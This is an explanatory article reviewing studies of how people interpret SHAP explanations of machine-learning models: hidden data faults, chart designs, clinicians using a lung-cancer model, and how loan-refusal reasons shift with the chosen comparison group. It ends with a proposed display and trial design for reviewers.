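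The researchers hid common faults in a census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. For example, they set the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem with the ages. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six hidden problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

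One participant checked the age pattern with a statistical test on the same data, found that the result matched SHAP, and wrote "All's good!" with the highest possible confidence rating. SHAP correctly showed that the model used the jump at 38, but the jump came from a fault in the data, which the model, the SHAP chart and the statistical test all reproduced. A loan officer and a model could agree for the same reason if both had learned from the same biased lending records.

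In the survey, some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Others saw the correct charts for the same model. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanation was. Few in either group voiced suspicion of the data, the model or the tool.

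Kaur and colleagues call the drop in confidence reassuring because it shows that people responded to what the charts contained. It is less reassuring for a reviewer, because the explanation was wrong and participants blamed the model, which had not changed.

Only 5.6% of people could accurately describe the score axis on a chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for a chart of the whole model. About half misunderstood these charts completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. These figures combine results for SHAP and the GAM, but people read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and found them less tiring.

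About two thirds of those surveyed still thought the model was more ready than not for deployment. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more sceptical of the model, although the link with scepticism was weak. So experience probably helps. Every participant had access to a brief tutorial, but the study gives no reason to think that it helped.

### What people read into a SHAP chart

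Better charts might solve part of this problem. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three common chart designs in two experiments with 267 and 279 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants answered questions about a model that predicted Boston house prices from 12 features.

A bar chart gives each feature one bar. A waterfall chart lays the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction for this house, so that readers can see the contributions add up. A force plot puts them in a single strip, with positive and negative contributions pushing in opposite directions. People did about equally well with the bar and waterfall charts, even on questions about adding contributions, which the waterfall chart is supposed to make easier. They did worse with the force plot in the first experiment.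 Redesigned waterfall and force plots brought no notable improvement in the second experiment.

The more important result came from asking participants what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. Nobody can work this out from Shapley values alone, but 91% of participants predicted a rise or a fall. Collaris and colleagues think people may have answered from common sense, for instance by assuming that more crime lowers house prices.

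A reader could make the same mistake with the refused applicant's chart. Her income has a Shapley value of -4 because it is low, and every extra unit would add 2.5 points to her score. The reader could instead take the -4 to mean that income lowers the score, and that more of it would lower the score further. Common sense helps the reader avoid this mistake with income, but it helps less with a postcode's code number or a feature that the bank has calculated from several others.

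The experiments measured how well people read charts, not how well they made decisions, but they suggest that showing the same numbers in a different chart won't stop readers from drawing conclusions the numbers don't support.

### Doctors who did better with a model and SHAP

The most encouraging result comes from a lung-cancer study. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors to predict how patients would respond to immunotherapy. Each doctor assessed ten patients, first from the clinical data and any available scans, then again with the model's predictions and SHAP charts, giving 200 assessments in each phase.

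One task was to predict whether the treatment would at least stop the cancer from progressing. The doctors' sensitivity, the share of patients with this outcome whom they correctly identified, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and their accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Specialists and non-specialists both improved in sensitivity, and the specialists' predictions agreed more with those of the other doctors.

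However, the treatment controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients, so a doctor who predicted success for everyone would have been right 65% of the time, as often as the doctors with the model. The published figures imply that the doctors correctly identified fewer of the patients whose cancer progressed when they used the model, about 24% compared with about 29% without it. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from predicting success more often.

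That could still be worthwhile if missing a patient who would benefit is worse than treating one who won't. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is also fairly thin. The gain was just statistically significant in one test (p = 0.043) but not in an analysis of the odds of a correct prediction (p = 0.1).

Doctors also had trouble telling good advice from bad. They followed 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions, but specialists also followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones, and the other doctors followed 63.6%. The gap should have been wide if the SHAP charts had helped doctors judge when to trust the model.

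The study's design cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because the doctors received both at once. They were also looking at each patient for the second time, which could have helped by itself. To measure what SHAP added, the researchers would have needed a group of doctors who saw only the prediction. The 2019 alert-processing study had that kind of comparison, and its reviewers did no better with SHAP.

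Some researchers have found a benefit from explanations alone. In an experiment reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), radiologists who saw heatmaps alongside a model's output were more accurate than those who saw only the output, but they overruled the model's incorrect outputs less often. A hospital that cares about average accuracy might accept that trade, but it is a problem for reviewers, whose job is to catch errors.

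Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about a prototype that warns of imminent heart failure. Most preferred SHAP to two other kinds of explanation because they found its chart intuitive. This is useful for designing a display, but the interviews measured only preference, and the fraud reviewers' confidence shows that a favourable impression does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

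### Two unsafe inferences

Together, these studies suggest how a ranking can mislead a careful reviewer. She compares it with her rough knowledge of what should matter in a loan decision. She takes a match as confirmation that the model decided soundly and a mismatch to mean that it made an error.

When a Shapley explanation matches a reviewer's own judgement of which features matter, the reviewer can miss a wrong attribution, a mistake they share with the model, or an error in the application itself. For example, income and debt might top the ranking for an applicant whose recorded income contains a typing error, and the plausible ranking would make the reviewer less likely to check the form.

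People are also good at finding plausible reasons for what an explanation shows. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, a participant with a scrambled SHAP chart explained that education, full-time private-sector work and marriage indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Somebody chose the features in a loan application because they seemed relevant, so almost any of them can support a reason for refusal.

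A mismatch may come from the analyst's choices or, as with the second loan officer, from the reviewer's question, rather than from a fault in the model.

Suppose a model relies on an improper feature in 10% of its refusals, and the Shapley ranking of features looks odd in 60% of those cases and in 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 refusals, 60 improper ones and 90 sound ones would have odd rankings. If a reviewer overturned every refusal with an odd ranking, 60% of the refusals she overturned would be sound. If she approved all the rest, she would let through 40 of the 100 improper refusals because their rankings looked normal.

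The ranking is still useful in this example, because an odd one raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 40%. That is a good reason to rerun the model with the suspicious feature changed, but not to overturn the decision. A normal-looking ranking is not a good reason to stop checking either.

### Rankings as stated reasons for a refusal

A bank may also turn the ranking into reasons it gives the applicant. The interface in the fraud-review audit turned each of the top Shapley values into a sentence for reviewers, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included these sentences, known as reason codes, to mirror compliance requirements in real systems.

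Such a sentence leaves out most of what the score means, including which group the value is high compared with and whether a high value raised or lowered the risk. The comparison group matters because the choice of group can change which reasons appear.

Suppose the bank gives the refused woman the three features that lowered her score the most. It could compare her either with all applicants or with approved ones, using the averages from the earlier example:

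| Position | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (-4) | Income (-5) |
| 2 | Debt (-3) | Debt (-3.8) |
| 3 | Postcode (-2) | Repayment history (-3) |
| 4 | Age (-0.5) | Postcode (-2) |

The bank's letter lists her postcode if it uses the first column, but replaces it with repayment history if it uses the second. A bank that wasn't supposed to use addresses could keep them out of its letters just by choosing its background data. This could happen unintentionally, since a developer might have good reasons to pick approved applicants as the background data.

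The second list is arguably closer to what she wants to know. But if the letter doesn't name the comparison group, a woman whose repayment record is better than average might reasonably think the bank has the wrong file.

The applicant may also read the reasons as advice, although even the lowest possible debt would not have got her the loan. A bank that wants to tell applicants what to change has to rerun the model with those changes.

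If a bank does use Shapley values for this purpose, it should fix one comparison group in advance, name it in the letter, and use it for everyone. It should also check separately whether the model used any forbidden feature, even one that ranks low on the list.

### What to show beside the ranking

Most of these problems come from information that a bar chart leaves out, so the bank could put that information next to the bars. For the refused woman, whose score was -8.5, the reviewer might see this:

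| Feature | Contribution compared with the average applicant | Typical sampling error with 50 background rows | Score if only this feature had its best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | -4 | 0.35 | 0.5 (approved) |
| Debt | -3 | 0.28 | -1.5 (refused) |
| Postcode | -2 | 0.14 | -4.5 (refused) |
| Repayment history | +1 | 0.57 | -1.5 (refused) |
| Age | -0.5 | 0.07 | -7.0 (refused) |

The heading of the second column names the comparison group. The third column covers only the error from sampling the background data. For repayment history, this error is more than half the size of the contribution, so its position is uncertain. Collaris and colleagues tested three chart designs, none of which shows uncertainty, and suggest adding it.

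The last column gives the answer that 91% of their participants tried to work out from the chart alone. For a forbidden feature, the bank should also show the result of changing it together with other features.

The table shows all five features, including those with small contributions. For a model with more features, the display should at least give the total contribution of the features it omits. Four bars might account for nearly all of one applicant's score and only a third of another's, and a reviewer who sees only the bars can't tell these cases apart.

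The reviewer also needs to know how often the model has been wrong about similar cases. The lung-cancer doctors would have been better placed to question the model if they had known this. For a loan, the display could show the share of past applicants with similar scores who repaid, if the bank has that information. The bank will often lack it for refused applicants, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid, and the display should make that clear.

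The reviewer should also record her own decision before she sees the score or the ranking, as the lung-cancer doctors did. The bank can then measure how often seeing them changes her decision and, once outcomes are known, how often the change was right.

None of these researchers tested a display like this, and the extra columns could only make reviewers more confident, as some of the Shapley versions did. The bank could find out by randomly assigning reviewers to see the model's score alone, with the ranking, with the full table, or with a different applicant's ranking. It should include refusals it knows to be wrong and count how many each group overturns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%, it would need about 1,500 independent reviews in each group, more than three times the average per condition in the fraud-review audit.
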